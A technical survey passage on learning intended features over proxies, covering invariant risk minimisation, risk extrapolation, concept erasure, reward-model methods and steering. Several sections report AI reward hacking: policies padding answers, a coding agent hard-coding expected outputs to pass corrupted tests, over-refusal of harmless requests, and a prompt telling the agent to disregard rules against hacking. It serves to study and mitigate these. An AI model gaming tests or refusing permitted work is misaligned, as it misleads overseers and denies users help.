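Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation to deal with this case. It looks for a representation on which a single readout is the best possible one in every environment. Let R_e(w∘h) be the average loss in environment e when the readout w acts on the representation h. The method solves

minimise Σₑ R_e(w∘h) over h and w, subject to w minimising R_e(w̄∘h) over all readouts w̄, for every training environment e.

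For squared error and cross-entropy, the best readout predicts the average label for each value of the representation. The constraint therefore requires each value of h to have the same average label in every environment where it occurs. In the example, h = a satisfies this, since the average label for a = 1 is 1 in both environments. But h = b does not, because the average label for b = 3 is 1 in the first environment and 3 in the second.

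The constraint is hard to impose on a neural network, because each candidate representation requires a separate search for the best readout in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty on how far w is from the best readout. This created a loophole. Multiplying h by a small number and dividing w by the same number leaves every output unchanged but shrinks the penalty. They closed it by fixing the readout at the number 1 and letting the rest of the network produce the whole output f(x). The practical objective, called IRMv1, is

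Σₑ [ R_e(f) + λ (dR_e(c·f)/dc at c = 1)² ],

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative measures whether multiplying all the outputs by some constant c would reduce the loss in environment e.

With the loss ½(f − y)², the derivative is the average of f(f − y). For the pooled readout (1/3, 1/3), it is 4/9 in the first environment and −4/9 in the second, so smaller outputs would reduce the loss in the first and larger outputs would reduce it in the second. The two derivatives cancel in the pooled loss, but the penalty squares them before adding. For the readout (1, 0), both derivatives are zero.

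Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0–4 as 0 and the digits 5–9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. They coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. A model that uses shape alone can therefore reach at most 75% accuracy, while one that uses colour alone reaches 85% on the training data.

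| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The penalty lowered training accuracy by about 17 points and raised test accuracy by about 50 points. The designer labelled each image with its environment but did not identify colour as the proxy. However, the task suits the method unusually well because it has one proxy, two environments that differ only in that proxy's reliability, and enough label noise to make the proxy the better predictor.

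### Too few environments

Two environments are not always enough, even in the running example. With noise of variance 1, the readout (−0.6, 0.4) also has zero penalty in both training environments, and its average error equals that of (1, 0). If the noise had a larger variance, a readout of this kind would have the lower average error, and training with a strong penalty would lead to it.

| Readout | How it arises | Error, b = 3y | Error, b = y | Error, b = −3y |
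|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Intended | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | Pooled training | 0.11 | 0.56 | 6.78 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | Lowest worst-case error | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8.08 |
| (−0.6, 0.4) | Second solution with zero penalty | 0.2 | 1.8 | 12.68 |

Adding a third environment with b = 2y removes the problem. For a fixed readout and b = ky, the derivative in the penalty is a quadratic function of k, and the coefficient of k² is 2w₂². A quadratic can be zero at two values of k, but if it is zero at three it is zero everywhere, which requires w₂ = 0. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem for linear models requires at least d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of the representation. With two inputs and a representation of rank 1, this is also three.

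*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a standard model of classification in which each input combines features whose relation to the label is fixed with dₑ "environmental" features whose relation varies. If the model is linear, invariant risk minimisation recovers the right predictor if and only if there are more than dₑ training environments. With dₑ or fewer, some combination of the environmental features has the same best weight in every training environment. Such a combination exists because its coefficients have to satisfy one linear equation per environment, and there are at least as many coefficients as equations. It passes the test for invariance and lowers the training error, so a predictor that includes it scores better on the objective.

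A photograph may have a great many environmental features, and few datasets come from that many distinct sources. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged that their theorem was pessimistic and noted that two environments were often enough in their experiments. But only one feature varied in Colored MNIST.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a stronger negative result for non-linear models. They construct a predictor that uses only the fixed features on inputs close to those of a training environment, and all features on other inputs. It matches the ideal predictor on nearly all the training data, and its penalty shrinks exponentially as dₑ grows. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, however, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model, and it is wrong almost every time if the environmental features have reversed their relation to the label. The theorem shows that the objective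 can't rule out such a predictor, but not that gradient descent would find it. The construction also needs environments that hardly overlap. In Colored MNIST, both environments contain the same kinds of image in different proportions, so a network has no separate region in which to behave differently.

### A penalty weaker than the definition

A predictor can also satisfy the practical penalty without satisfying the definition. The definition requires that no other function of the representation would do better in any environment, but the penalty tests only whether multiplying the outputs by a constant would. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in a reduced version of Colored MNIST, where the input is one bit for shape and one for colour, each +1 or −1.

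In their failing case, shape matches the label 90% of the time. Colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% in the test environment. A predictor that satisfies the full definition ignores colour, and its loss (half the squared error) is 0.18 in every environment. Ordinary training gives a test loss of 0.28, and adding the penalty from the practical version of invariant risk minimisation raises it to 0.38.

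The predictor it chooses outputs about 0.96 when both bits are +1, and 0.29 when shape is +1 and colour is −1. The average label for the second combination is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second, so the output of 0.29 is too low in both, and its relation to the label changes between them. The output of 0.96 is slightly too high in both environments, but the bits agree much more often than they disagree, so the two errors balance. No rescaling of the outputs would reduce the loss, so the penalty is zero.

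Adding environments with different colour reliability doesn't help. For a fixed predictor, the derivative in the penalty changes linearly with colour's reliability. If the derivative is zero in two environments, it is zero in all of them, including the test environment where the predictor does badly. The original Colored MNIST has the same problem, but its label noise happens to make the shape-only predictor the better of the solutions with zero penalty.

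Kamath and colleagues add that invariance is fragile when data are limited, because a predictor that is exactly invariant across the true distributions will usually look slightly non-invariant in finite samples from them. They also report a 2021 comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the inventors of invariant risk minimisation. It found that ordinary training matched the best methods for generalising to new environments, given current networks and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the inputs). One possible reason is that in ordinary image recognition the picture nearly determines the label, so pooled training already favours the intended feature. The comparison is strong evidence against using the penalty as a routine improvement, but weaker evidence against using it on tasks with noisy labels and a strong proxy, for which Arjovsky and colleagues designed it.

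Research on the principle has continued. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025), for instance, studies it for unlabeled data, which the original definition doesn't cover.

### Equal errors across environments

Risk extrapolation replaces the test on the readout with a simpler one, which is that the model should do equally well in every training environment. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) starts from worst-case training, which guards against every mixture of the training environments. A mixture gives each environment a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to 1. Krueger and colleagues also allow negative weights, down to a limit λ_min. With m environments, the objective is then

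(1 − mλ_min) maxₑ R_e + λ_min Σₑ R_e.

With two environments and λ_min = −1, this is twice the larger error minus the smaller one. The model is preparing for an environment that differs from the better one in the same way as the worse one does, but by twice as much. As λ_min falls further, the objective comes to require equal errors. A simpler variant, V-REx, adds a multiple of the variance of the errors to the ordinary loss:

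Σₑ R_e + β Var(R₁, …, R_m).

*Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) explains that researchers use the variance in practice because it makes the objective smoother to optimise.

Both forms can raise the training error by design, since one way to equalise the errors is to do worse in the easiest environment. This is desirable on Colored MNIST, because a model that relies on colour does better where colour is more reliable, so equalising its errors pushes it towards shape.

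In the noisy running example, however, a strong variance penalty with two environments leads to the readout (0.4, 0.4), whose errors are equal at 0.4 and lower than those of (1, 0). Adding a third environment with b = 2y breaks this equality, because the readout's error there is only 0.08. By the same argument about quadratics, only readouts with w₂ = 0 have equal errors in all three environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their negative results also apply to risk extrapolation and similar methods.

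Equal errors are also the wrong target if one environment is harder than another. If the noise e has variance 1 in one environment and 2 in another, the intended readout has errors of 1 and 2, so its variance penalty is positive even though its invariant risk minimisation penalty is still zero. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a model that has learned too little from data that are inherently noisy, and can force equally bad predictions in every environment. However, it can help when the mix of inputs changes between environments but the correct answer for each input does not. Invariant risk minimisation doesn't help in that case, because every environment already has the same best predictor. On versions of Colored MNIST and simulated robotics tasks that combined the two kinds of change, they report that risk extrapolation did significantly better than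 invariant risk minimisation. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) objected that the variance penalty lacked a theoretical justification, and proposed a slightly modified penalty with a rule for setting its strength.

### Naming the change

Instead of relying on differences between environments, a designer can name a variable Z that should not matter. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this into a definition. Let X(z) be the input that would have occurred if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

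f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

For example, a model that predicts whether shoppers will find a product review helpful might change its prediction when "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!". If the designer thinks sentiment shouldn't affect the prediction, the model fails the test for invariance.

Nobody observes both versions of the same review, so a developer usually can't train on the definition directly. Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that any counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data, and these depend on how the data arose. For helpfulness votes, the text causes the label. If sentiment and helpfulness are associated because of a common cause, such as the type of product, then f(X) must be statistically independent of Z. If the label instead causes the text, as when a reviewer's opinion of a film shapes the review, then f(X) must be independent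 of Z among examples with the same label. This second condition also applies in some cases where the text causes the label but the association comes from how the data were selected.

Each condition gives a penalty based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are the same. If Z and the label Y each take the values 0 and 1, the penalties are

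marginal: MMD[P(f | Z=0), P(f | Z=1)]

conditional: MMD[P(f | Z=0, Y=0), P(f | Z=1, Y=0)] + MMD[P(f | Z=0, Y=1), P(f | Z=1, Y=1)].

Choosing the wrong penalty can make a model less accurate. Suppose a model predicts from a review's text whether the reviewer liked a film, and Z is the film's genre. If 80% of romantic comedy reviews are positive but only 40% of horror reviews are, a perfect predictor's rates of positive predictions will differ between genres in the same way. The marginal penalty penalizes that difference, which pushes the model towards mistakes. The conditional penalty compares genres separately for positive and negative reviews, so it is zero for a perfect predictor.

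When the causal assumptions hold, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest training loss does at least as well as any other counterfactually invariant predictor on certain new data sources. These sources must have the same causal structure and the same overall frequency of each label as the training data, and differ only in how Z and Y are associated. For data in which the text causes the label, the theorem needs further assumptions. One is that, once we know Z and the part of the text that Z doesn't affect, the rest of the text adds no information about the label.

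The penalties don't guarantee invariance, because a predictor can satisfy the statistical condition without being invariant. The condition applies to whole distributions, so changes to individual predictions can cancel out, and it can't test how the model responds to values of Z that are missing from the data. Veitch and colleagues think this gap is unavoidable without counterfactual examples, but they found that the appropriate penalty worked well in experiments on text.

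### Reward models that should ignore length

In a reward model, Z might be the length of an answer, its formatting, or its sycophancy, meaning how far it flatters the user or agrees with them regardless of the facts. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) describes several methods aimed at such features. One, ODIN, splits the reward into a part for quality and a part for length. Another, from Wang et al. (2025), adds an MMD penalty that can be applied to length, sycophancy and other features.

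A marginal penalty, which requires the reward to be independent of length across all answers, can penalize a reward that depends only on correctness. Suppose correct solutions to a set of mathematics problems average 300 words and incorrect ones 200, because the incorrect ones skip steps. A reward based only on correctness would then be higher for longer answers on average, even though padding a wrong answer would not raise its reward. A conditional penalty avoids this problem by checking whether the reward varies with length separately among correct answers and among incorrect ones, but someone has to know which answers are correct.

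A developer can also change the data instead of the loss, by adding pairs of answers that differ only in the feature that shouldn't matter. Take the earlier reward, w₁ × quality + w₂ × length, with comparisons that left many combinations of the two weights tied. The developer now takes an answer, pads it without changing its content, and includes the pair twice, once with each version marked as preferred. If d is the difference between the two rewards, the average Bradley–Terry loss on the pair is

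−½ ln σ(d) − ½ ln σ(−d),

which is lowest at d = 0. Since the two answers have equal quality, d is w₂ times the difference in length, so the new pairs push w₂ towards zero while the original comparisons keep w₁ positive.

Recombining existing answers takes less work. The developer pairs a good answer to one prompt with an answer to a different prompt and marks the relevant answer as preferred. Since the irrelevant answer is often longer, length stops predicting the preference. However, such pairs are easy to judge on relevance alone, so the reward model learns less from them about fine differences in quality between two relevant answers.

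Edited pairs isolate a feature precisely, but only if the edit changes nothing else. If a language model writes the padding, the padding may differ in style from the original answers, and the reward model can learn to recognise that style. Retraining on skin photographs with patches pasted into them appears to have introduced a new proxy in the same way.

Yang and colleagues object that methods aimed at particular features require developers to list those features in advance, although nobody can anticipate everything a policy might exploit. Their alternative splits the model's representation into a part that determines the reward and a part that should contain no information about it, without using labels for length or sycophancy. They trained reward models this way on mathematics and dialogue, starting from seven-billion-parameter language models, and then trained policies against them.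 They report more accurate reward models, better policies, and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy than with the existing methods they compared. The results show that the method can suppress known proxies without labels for them, but researchers already knew to test for length and sycophancy, so it is still unclear how the method handles proxies nobody has thought of.

### Testing against requirements the model has not seen

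*Alignment via Generalization*, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua published in October 2026, extends the idea from environments to requirements. Each requirement is a triple (ℓ, D, τ), consisting of a loss function, a distribution of examples and the highest acceptable average loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit the error in imitating people on ordinary roads, and another the rate of collisions in hazardous situations. The designer's intention is represented by a distribution 𝒯 over such requirements, and the goal is a model h that minimises

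P[ E_{x∼D} ℓ(h, x) > τ ] for (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from 𝒯,

which is the probability of violating a randomly drawn requirement. The threshold matters because once the car imitates people well enough, imitating them even better can't make up for collisions.

Developers already hold back some examples to test whether a model has learned more than its training set. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose holding back whole requirements as well. Suppose a developer tests a finished model on n fresh requirements, with k fresh examples for each, and accepts it only if it passes every one. All losses lie between 0 and 1. If the model in fact violates more than a fraction ε of requirements by a margin greater than γ, its probability of passing every test is at most δ, provided that

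k ≥ ln 2/(2γ²) and n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ)/ε.

For ε = δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the test needs 120 requirements with 35 examples each, or 4,200 examples in all. The result holds for a model of any size, as long as the developer fixed the model before drawing the tests. The probability that an accepted model is good also depends on how many bad models the developer submits, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

Measuring how much worse a model does on new requirements than on its training requirements takes far more data. The simplest method, which measures the gap in average squared violation, needs about 14,000 fresh requirements for an accuracy ε of 0.05 at the same confidence. A more elaborate method needs fewer examples in total, but the number of requirements still grows with 1/ε², which is provably unavoidable in the worst case.

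They also give a training procedure, proxy-boosting, which trains a model on a weighted average of the requirements, raises the weights of those the model violates, and repeats. The result is an ensemble that picks one of the trained models at random each time it is used. The ensemble provably satisfies every training requirement on average over that random choice, under the strong assumptions that some single model satisfies all the requirements by a margin and that the optimiser comes close to the best model for every weighting. The theorem gives about 24,000 rounds as sufficient for 100 requirements, a margin of 0.1 after allowing for the optimiser's error, and 95% confidence. Since each round trains a model, the theorem shows what is possible in principle more than it provides a practical method for large networks.

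Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua name as the main open question how many training requirements a model needs before it will satisfy new ones. The tests are also limited by the choice of 𝒯. In the noise-free running example, if every requirement uses data in which b = 3a, the readout (0.1, 0.3) passes all 120 tests and would pass any number of additional tests on such data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could propose requirements and search for missing ones, but they warn that it might share blind spots with the model under test.

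### Knowing which changes are irrelevant

Every method here needs information that the original training data didn't contain or that the developer threw away. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example of information being thrown away. The handwritten digits behind MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and the dataset's creators shuffled them to give the training and test sets similar mixtures of writers. Shuffling made the test fairer by the usual standard, but it also removed the record of what stayed the same from one writer to the next. A developer who keeps track of where each example came from can at least look for unstable relations.

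Dividing a dataset after collection is a poor substitute for collecting data from different environments. A random split gives both halves the same distribution, so no relation differs between them. Splitting on a measured variable produces differences, but it can introduce new spurious correlations or destroy the relation the developer wants to keep.

Even when environments truly differ, comparing them shows only which features have a stable relation to the label, and those may not be the intended features. Suppose colour in Colored MNIST had matched the label equally often in both training environments, while label noise differed, so that shape was more reliable in one than in the other. A method that looks for a stable relation to the label would then have kept colour and discarded shape. In the two-bit version, the two features are mathematically interchangeable, and only the designer's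 choice of environments makes one of them the proxy.

A designer who names the variable makes the same decision, but earlier. Veitch and colleagues say that the analyst has to judge whether an association is spurious, and that the judgement depends on how the model will be used. For example, a film's genre helps predict its rating. A company forecasting ratings may want the model to use genre, while one measuring what reviewers think of a particular film may not, even though the data are the same.

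## Constraints on representations and updates

A designer can also intervene inside the model by deleting a proxy's direction from the representation, keeping the readout from using the proxy, or preventing gradient descent from moving the weights towards it. These methods still need information that separates the proxy from the intended feature, which may be labels for the proxy, a few hundred examples of cheating, or some clean training data, depending on the method.

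### Erasing a direction

*LEACE* (2023) works out what a linear method must do to remove a concept z, such as a person's gender, from a representation h. Let z be 0 or 1. The representation "linearly guards" z if, for every loss that is convex in the prediction, such as squared error or cross-entropy, no readout of the form w · h + c predicts z with a lower average loss than the best constant does.

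The condition is that h has the same mean in both groups. By Jensen's inequality, a group's average loss is at least the loss at the group's average prediction, which is w · E[h | z] + c. If the two means are equal, this average prediction is the same number for both groups, so a constant does at least as well as the readout. If the means differ, the gradient of the cross-entropy at the best constant is not zero, so some linear readout improves on it. Since

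Cov(h, z) = P(z = 1) (E[h | z = 1] − E[h]),

the means are equal exactly when every coordinate of h has zero covariance with z.

A linear map P changes the covariance to P Cov(h, z), so it guards the concept if and only if it sends the vector Cov(h, z) to zero. Many maps do this, including one that deletes everything. LEACE is the one that changes the representation least, in mean squared distance:

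r(h) = h − M⁺ΠM(h − E[h]).

Here M rescales the representation so that it varies equally in all directions, Π projects onto the direction M Cov(h, z), and M⁺ undoes the rescaling. The calculation uses only means and covariances, so it takes very little compute and requires no training.

In the running example, suppose the concept to erase is b. For a numerical concept, zero covariance means that no linear readout predicts it with lower squared error than a constant does. In the training data b = 3a, so the covariances of a and b with the concept are in the ratio 1 to 3, and the eraser has to map the vector (1, 3) to zero. But every training representation is a multiple of (1, 3), so erasing the proxy also erases the intended feature.

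A few examples that break the correlation between the intended feature a and the proxy b hardly help LEACE preserve a. If a averages zero, and b = 3a in 99 examples out of a hundred but −3a in the other, LEACE turns (a, b) into (a − 0.327b, 0). The first coordinate is 0.02a in the ordinary examples and 1.98a in the exceptions, and only 4% of the intended feature's variance remains. If the designer instead fits the eraser on data in which a and b vary independently, it produces (a, 0) and keeps the intended feature in full. Such data need labels for the proxy but not for the task, so they may be easier to obtain than a second training environment.

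*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes SPLINCE, a variant that removes the representation's covariance with the concept while preserving its covariance with the task label. This can't help when b = 3a throughout, because the representation's covariances with the label and the proxy then point in the same direction, and no linear map can remove one and keep the other.

The guarantee also doesn't cover non-linear readouts. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 when z = 0, and is +1 or −1 with equal probability when z = 1. Its mean is 0 in both cases, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but the square of the coordinate equals z. Later layers of a network are non-linear and could compute something equivalent. *LEACE* addresses this with "concept scrubbing", which erases the concept again at every layer. The argument for it is that networks seem to encode features largely in linear subspaces, which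 is an empirical observation and not part of the theorem.

Even a linear score can remain informative under a different measure. Suppose the coordinate is 0 when z = 0, while for z = 1 it is 0.1 nine times out of ten and −0.9 otherwise. The means are again equal, but an example with z = 1 outscores one with z = 0 in 90% of random pairs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that the guarantee concerns average convex loss, whereas AUROC, a standard measure of detection, counts how often a score ranks such pairs correctly.

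### Compressing a reward model's representation

A developer without labels for the proxy can try to make a reward model discard everything that doesn't help it predict preferences. *InfoRM* (2024) does this with an information bottleneck. It inserts a code s between the language model's representation and the reward. Each coordinate of s is random, with a mean μ and a variance σ² that the network computes from the representation. The loss is the usual preference loss plus a multiple of

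½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

for each coordinate, which is the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution. This charge is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1, and a coordinate that has those values for every input is pure noise. Training therefore keeps information in the code only if it lowers the preference loss by more than it costs.

The bottleneck removes features that don't help predict preferences, but a proxy does help predict them. In the running example, a and b predict the target equally well and take the same amount of information to encode. The method is therefore likely to remove accidental patterns and noise more reliably than proxies that track the label closely.

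The evidence on InfoRM is mixed. The original experiments used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and made 25% of the preference labels wrong. Policies trained against InfoRM resisted reward hacking better than those trained against a standard reward model with a KL penalty, at various penalty strengths. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) adds that InfoRM's latent code can help detect hacking. In that code, answers that GPT-4 judged to be hacked lay unusually far from the answers the model gave before reinforcement learning, relative to the spread of those earlier answers.

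Yang and colleagues, however, found that InfoRM failed badly on mathematics. On problems like those in the training data, their policy got 66.9% of final answers right before reinforcement learning and 48.0% after training against an InfoRM reward model. The policy had begun producing incomplete solutions without a final answer in the required format, so the grader often had no answer to check. The existing reward models in this comparison tended to give longer solutions lower scores, which may have contributed.

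### Splitting the representation

Yang and colleagues' own method, CausalRM, makes its split with two such codes. The reward is a linear function of the first, s_c, which has 128 numbers. The second, s_n, has 512 numbers and is meant to hold everything else. The encoder that produces the two codes is trained, along with the language model, to minimise

L_pref + 0.001 KL_c + 0.001 KL_n + 0.001 L_rec − 0.05 L_adv.

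L_pref is the preference loss, and KL_c and KL_n are the bottleneck penalties on the two codes. L_rec is the error when a linear map reconstructs the original representation from both codes together, so it discourages the encoder from discarding information. L_adv is the loss of an extra readout, the adversary, that predicts the preference from s_n. Training updates the adversary's weights to lower L_adv but reverses the sign of the gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder's updates make the preference harder to predict from s_n.

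These losses don't obviously keep a proxy out of s_c. A proxy predicts preferences on the training data, so the adversary can use it, and the encoder can raise L_adv by removing it from s_n. The reconstruction term still favors keeping the information, so the encoder can move it to s_c, where it can affect the reward. Yang and colleagues assume that the factors relevant to reward can be separated from spurious ones. They prove that s_c can be recovered up to an invertible transformation under certain conditions, but acknowledge that recovering causes from preference data alone is an open problem in general.

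The results are better than one would expect from this argument. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset and 20% of the rejected ones, which made it a strong proxy. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both. Accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points for the standard reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM, compared with models trained on the unaltered data. The experiment tests sensitivity to a fixed opening phrase, although Yang and colleagues call it a test of sycophancy. It does not test whether the reward model favours answers that agree with the user.

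On mathematics, CausalRM's average reward varied little with answer length. The standard deviation of the average reward across length groups was 0.03, compared with 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for the MMD penalty, both of which use length as a labelled proxy. Changing a solution's final answer shifted CausalRM's reward more than the other models' rewards, which suggests that its low sensitivity to length was not due to responding weakly to everything.

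The policy trained against CausalRM got 74.0% of final answers right on problems like those in the training data, compared with 67.8% for a standard reward model and 72.5% for GoalRM, the strongest existing method in the comparison. Training the reward model took slightly longer, 6.5 hours instead of 6.2.

It is less clear which part of the method is responsible for the gains. In the test with the added phrase, removing the adversary lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Removing the compression penalty on s_c, the code that sets the reward, lowered it by 0.5 points, removing the penalty on s_n lowered it by 6.7, and removing both penalties lowered it by 24.6. Compression therefore matters a great deal, but the penalty on s_c matters little by itself, and the causal account doesn't explain why.

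Removing the split lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. However, the version without the split has exactly the same accuracy as InfoRM on every benchmark, so it appears to be the same run. InfoRM's compression penalty had a weight of 0.1, a hundred times CausalRM's, and Yang and colleagues found that even a weight of 0.01 on s_c reduced their own method's accuracy. Some of the advantage may therefore come from weaker compression rather than the split.

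### Finding proxy features in a reconstructed reward

A developer may discover a problem only after reinforcement learning, and may not have access to the reward model that caused it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to recover the reward from the policy's behaviour, find the features responsible for hacking, and retrain the policy without them. If reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has reached its optimum, the reward satisfies

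R(x, y) = β ln [π_after(y | x) / π_before(y | x)] + an offset that depends only on x.

An answer that became much more likely must therefore have had a high reward. To estimate R, the method trains a new network to score one answer from the later policy above four from the earlier one. As in preference training, the offset does not affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

The researchers tested the reconstruction on five known reward models. The rank correlation between true and reconstructed rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although they claim in the paper's introduction that it was at least 0.89 in every case. Policies trained on the reconstructed rewards won 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons with the originals, where 50% would mean the two were equally good.

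The next step splits the reconstructed reward into features. A sparse autoencoder, which is a network that learns to rebuild each representation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, is fitted to the layer just before the reward. Because the reward is linear in that layer, it becomes a sum of contributions ωᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ is the strength of feature i and ωᵢ is the reward per unit of that strength. The developer also supplies between about 100 and 500 hacked answers. The hacking index of feature i is

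Hᵢ = (average contribution on hacked answers − average contribution on all answers) / standard deviation on all answers.

The method flags a feature if its index exceeds 2.0 and its average contribution on hacked answers is positive. Suppose a feature for helpfulness normally contributes 2.0 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and contributes 2.2 on hacked answers. Its index is 0.4, so the method does not flag it. A feature for restating the question might normally contribute 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and contribute 1.0 on hacked answers. Its index is 2.5, so the method flags it, even though it contributes less than the helpfulness feature. For a policy that had learned to write overly long answers, the method flagged 22 features, which the researchers grouped into elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists.

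The flagged features add up to R_hack and the others to R_clean. Beigi and colleagues test four repairs. The developer can retrain the policy on R_clean alone, subtract a multiple of R_hack as a penalty, or maximise R_clean while keeping R_hack below a limit. The fourth repair, which takes the least compute, samples 16 answers to each prompt and fine-tunes the policy to imitate the one with the best penalised reward. The table shows the results for hacking in a simulation with a known true reward, for excessive length, and for refusal of harmless requests.

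| Method | True reward | Proxy minus true reward | Win rate at equal length | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 3.52 | 1.86 | 50.0% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 54.8% | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | not reported | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| R_clean alone | 4.21 | 0.62 | 63.5% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Penalty on R_hack | 4.38 | 0.41 | 67.2% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
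| Limit on R_hack | 4.35 | 0.45 | 68.5% | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Imitating selected answers | 4.12 | 0.71 | 71.8% | 11.5% | 90.2% |

The repaired policies refused fewer harmless requests without refusing fewer harmful ones, which is encouraging. The evidence on general ability is weaker. The paper claims that capabilities stay within 3% of the original model's, but its knowledge and mathematics test scores come from policies trained on the full reconstructed reward, before any repair.

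The hacked answers serve the same purpose as a second environment, because they show the proxy without the quality that usually comes with it. The developer therefore has to recognise the hack before the method can find the features behind it, which Beigi and colleagues list as a limitation. The autoencoder also has to represent the proxy and the intended feature separately, and it may not do so if the two always occur together in its data. The repairs that use reinforcement learning take about 20 to 50 GPU-hours for a seven-billion-parameter model, and the imitation method takes 5 to 10.

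### Steering and ablation during fine-tuning

A developer who can find an unwanted direction before fine-tuning can try to stop the model from learning to use it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a way to do this with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. Given a plain-language description of a trait, an automated procedure records the model's internal activity when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. The vector is the difference between the two averages. Subtracting it from the representation while the model answers weakens the trait.

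Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning, so the weights don't have to change to produce the trait. Suppose the fine-tuning answers show a trait at strength 1, the model starts at strength 0, and the loss is the squared difference. If the added vector supplies a strength of α, gradient descent stops once the weights supply the remaining 1 − α. With α = 1, the weights don't move, and the trait is absent when the developer removes the vector. With α = 0.6, the model keeps a strength of 0.4. With α = 1.5, it ends at −0.5, so too much steering pushes the model below its starting point.

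Gradient starvation is useful here, because the added vector removes the error that would otherwise have trained the trait into the model. But the vector supplies the same amount of the trait in every training example. The proxy in the running example varies with the input, so a constant vector can't replace it.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, also from 2025, deletes the unwanted direction during fine-tuning, so the model has to fit the data without it. In the running example, deleting (0, 1) turns every representation into (a, 0). This makes the gradient for w₂ zero, so a run that starts from zero weights ends at the intended readout, (1, 0). The readout stays the same when the deletion stops.

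However, ablation doesn't remove reliance the model already has. If the readout starts at (0.1, 0.3), the same training ends at (1, 0.3), because w₂ never changes. Once the designer restores b, the score on ordinary data is 1.9a instead of a. The designer also has to find the right direction to ablate, which again requires data that separate the two features.

### Steering a coding agent away from cheating

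Representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by editing its representations, can also work after training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (October 2026), Meek, Cox and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-27B, a language model acting as a coding agent. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, which corrupts the tests for ordinary programming problems so that a program can pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. The honest response is to submit a correct program that fails the tests.

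The steering direction u for hacking was computed from 24 of the model's transcripts, using sentence labels from another language model. For each transcript that contained sentences about hacking, the average representation of the other sentences was subtracted from that of the hacking sentences. Averaging these differences over transcripts gives one vector, and the same procedure for sentences in which the model declined to hack gives a second. Both vectors are rescaled to length 1, and u is the difference between them.

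They then compared two ways of using such a direction. Activation addition shifts every representation by the same amount. Activation capping changes only representations that project too far along a direction v:

h ← h − max(0, v · h − τ) v,

where τ is the highest projection allowed. They also trained a separate vector by gradient descent to make statements such as "I should not cheat here" more likely and hacking sentences less likely. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout.

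| Intervention | Hacked the impossible tasks | Submitted honestly | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Written rules against hacking in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Cap along u, τ = −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap along u, τ = −12 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Shift of 6 away from u | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Shift of 16 along the trained vector | 0% | 92% | 82% |

Each figure comes from 60 runs, on 30 tasks with two random seeds each. The fall in hacking is much larger than chance would explain, but chance could explain the differences in the last column. The 90% confidence interval is 65% to 83% for the unmodified model and 72% to 88% for the trained vector at this strength. At a slightly higher strength, the same vector solved 72% of the original tasks.

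Written rules worked about as well as steering and added almost no overhead. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are less robust, because adding an instruction to pass the tests and disregard any conflicting rules undid most of the benefit. But the comparison didn't include a steered model given the same instruction, so it doesn't show that steering is more robust.

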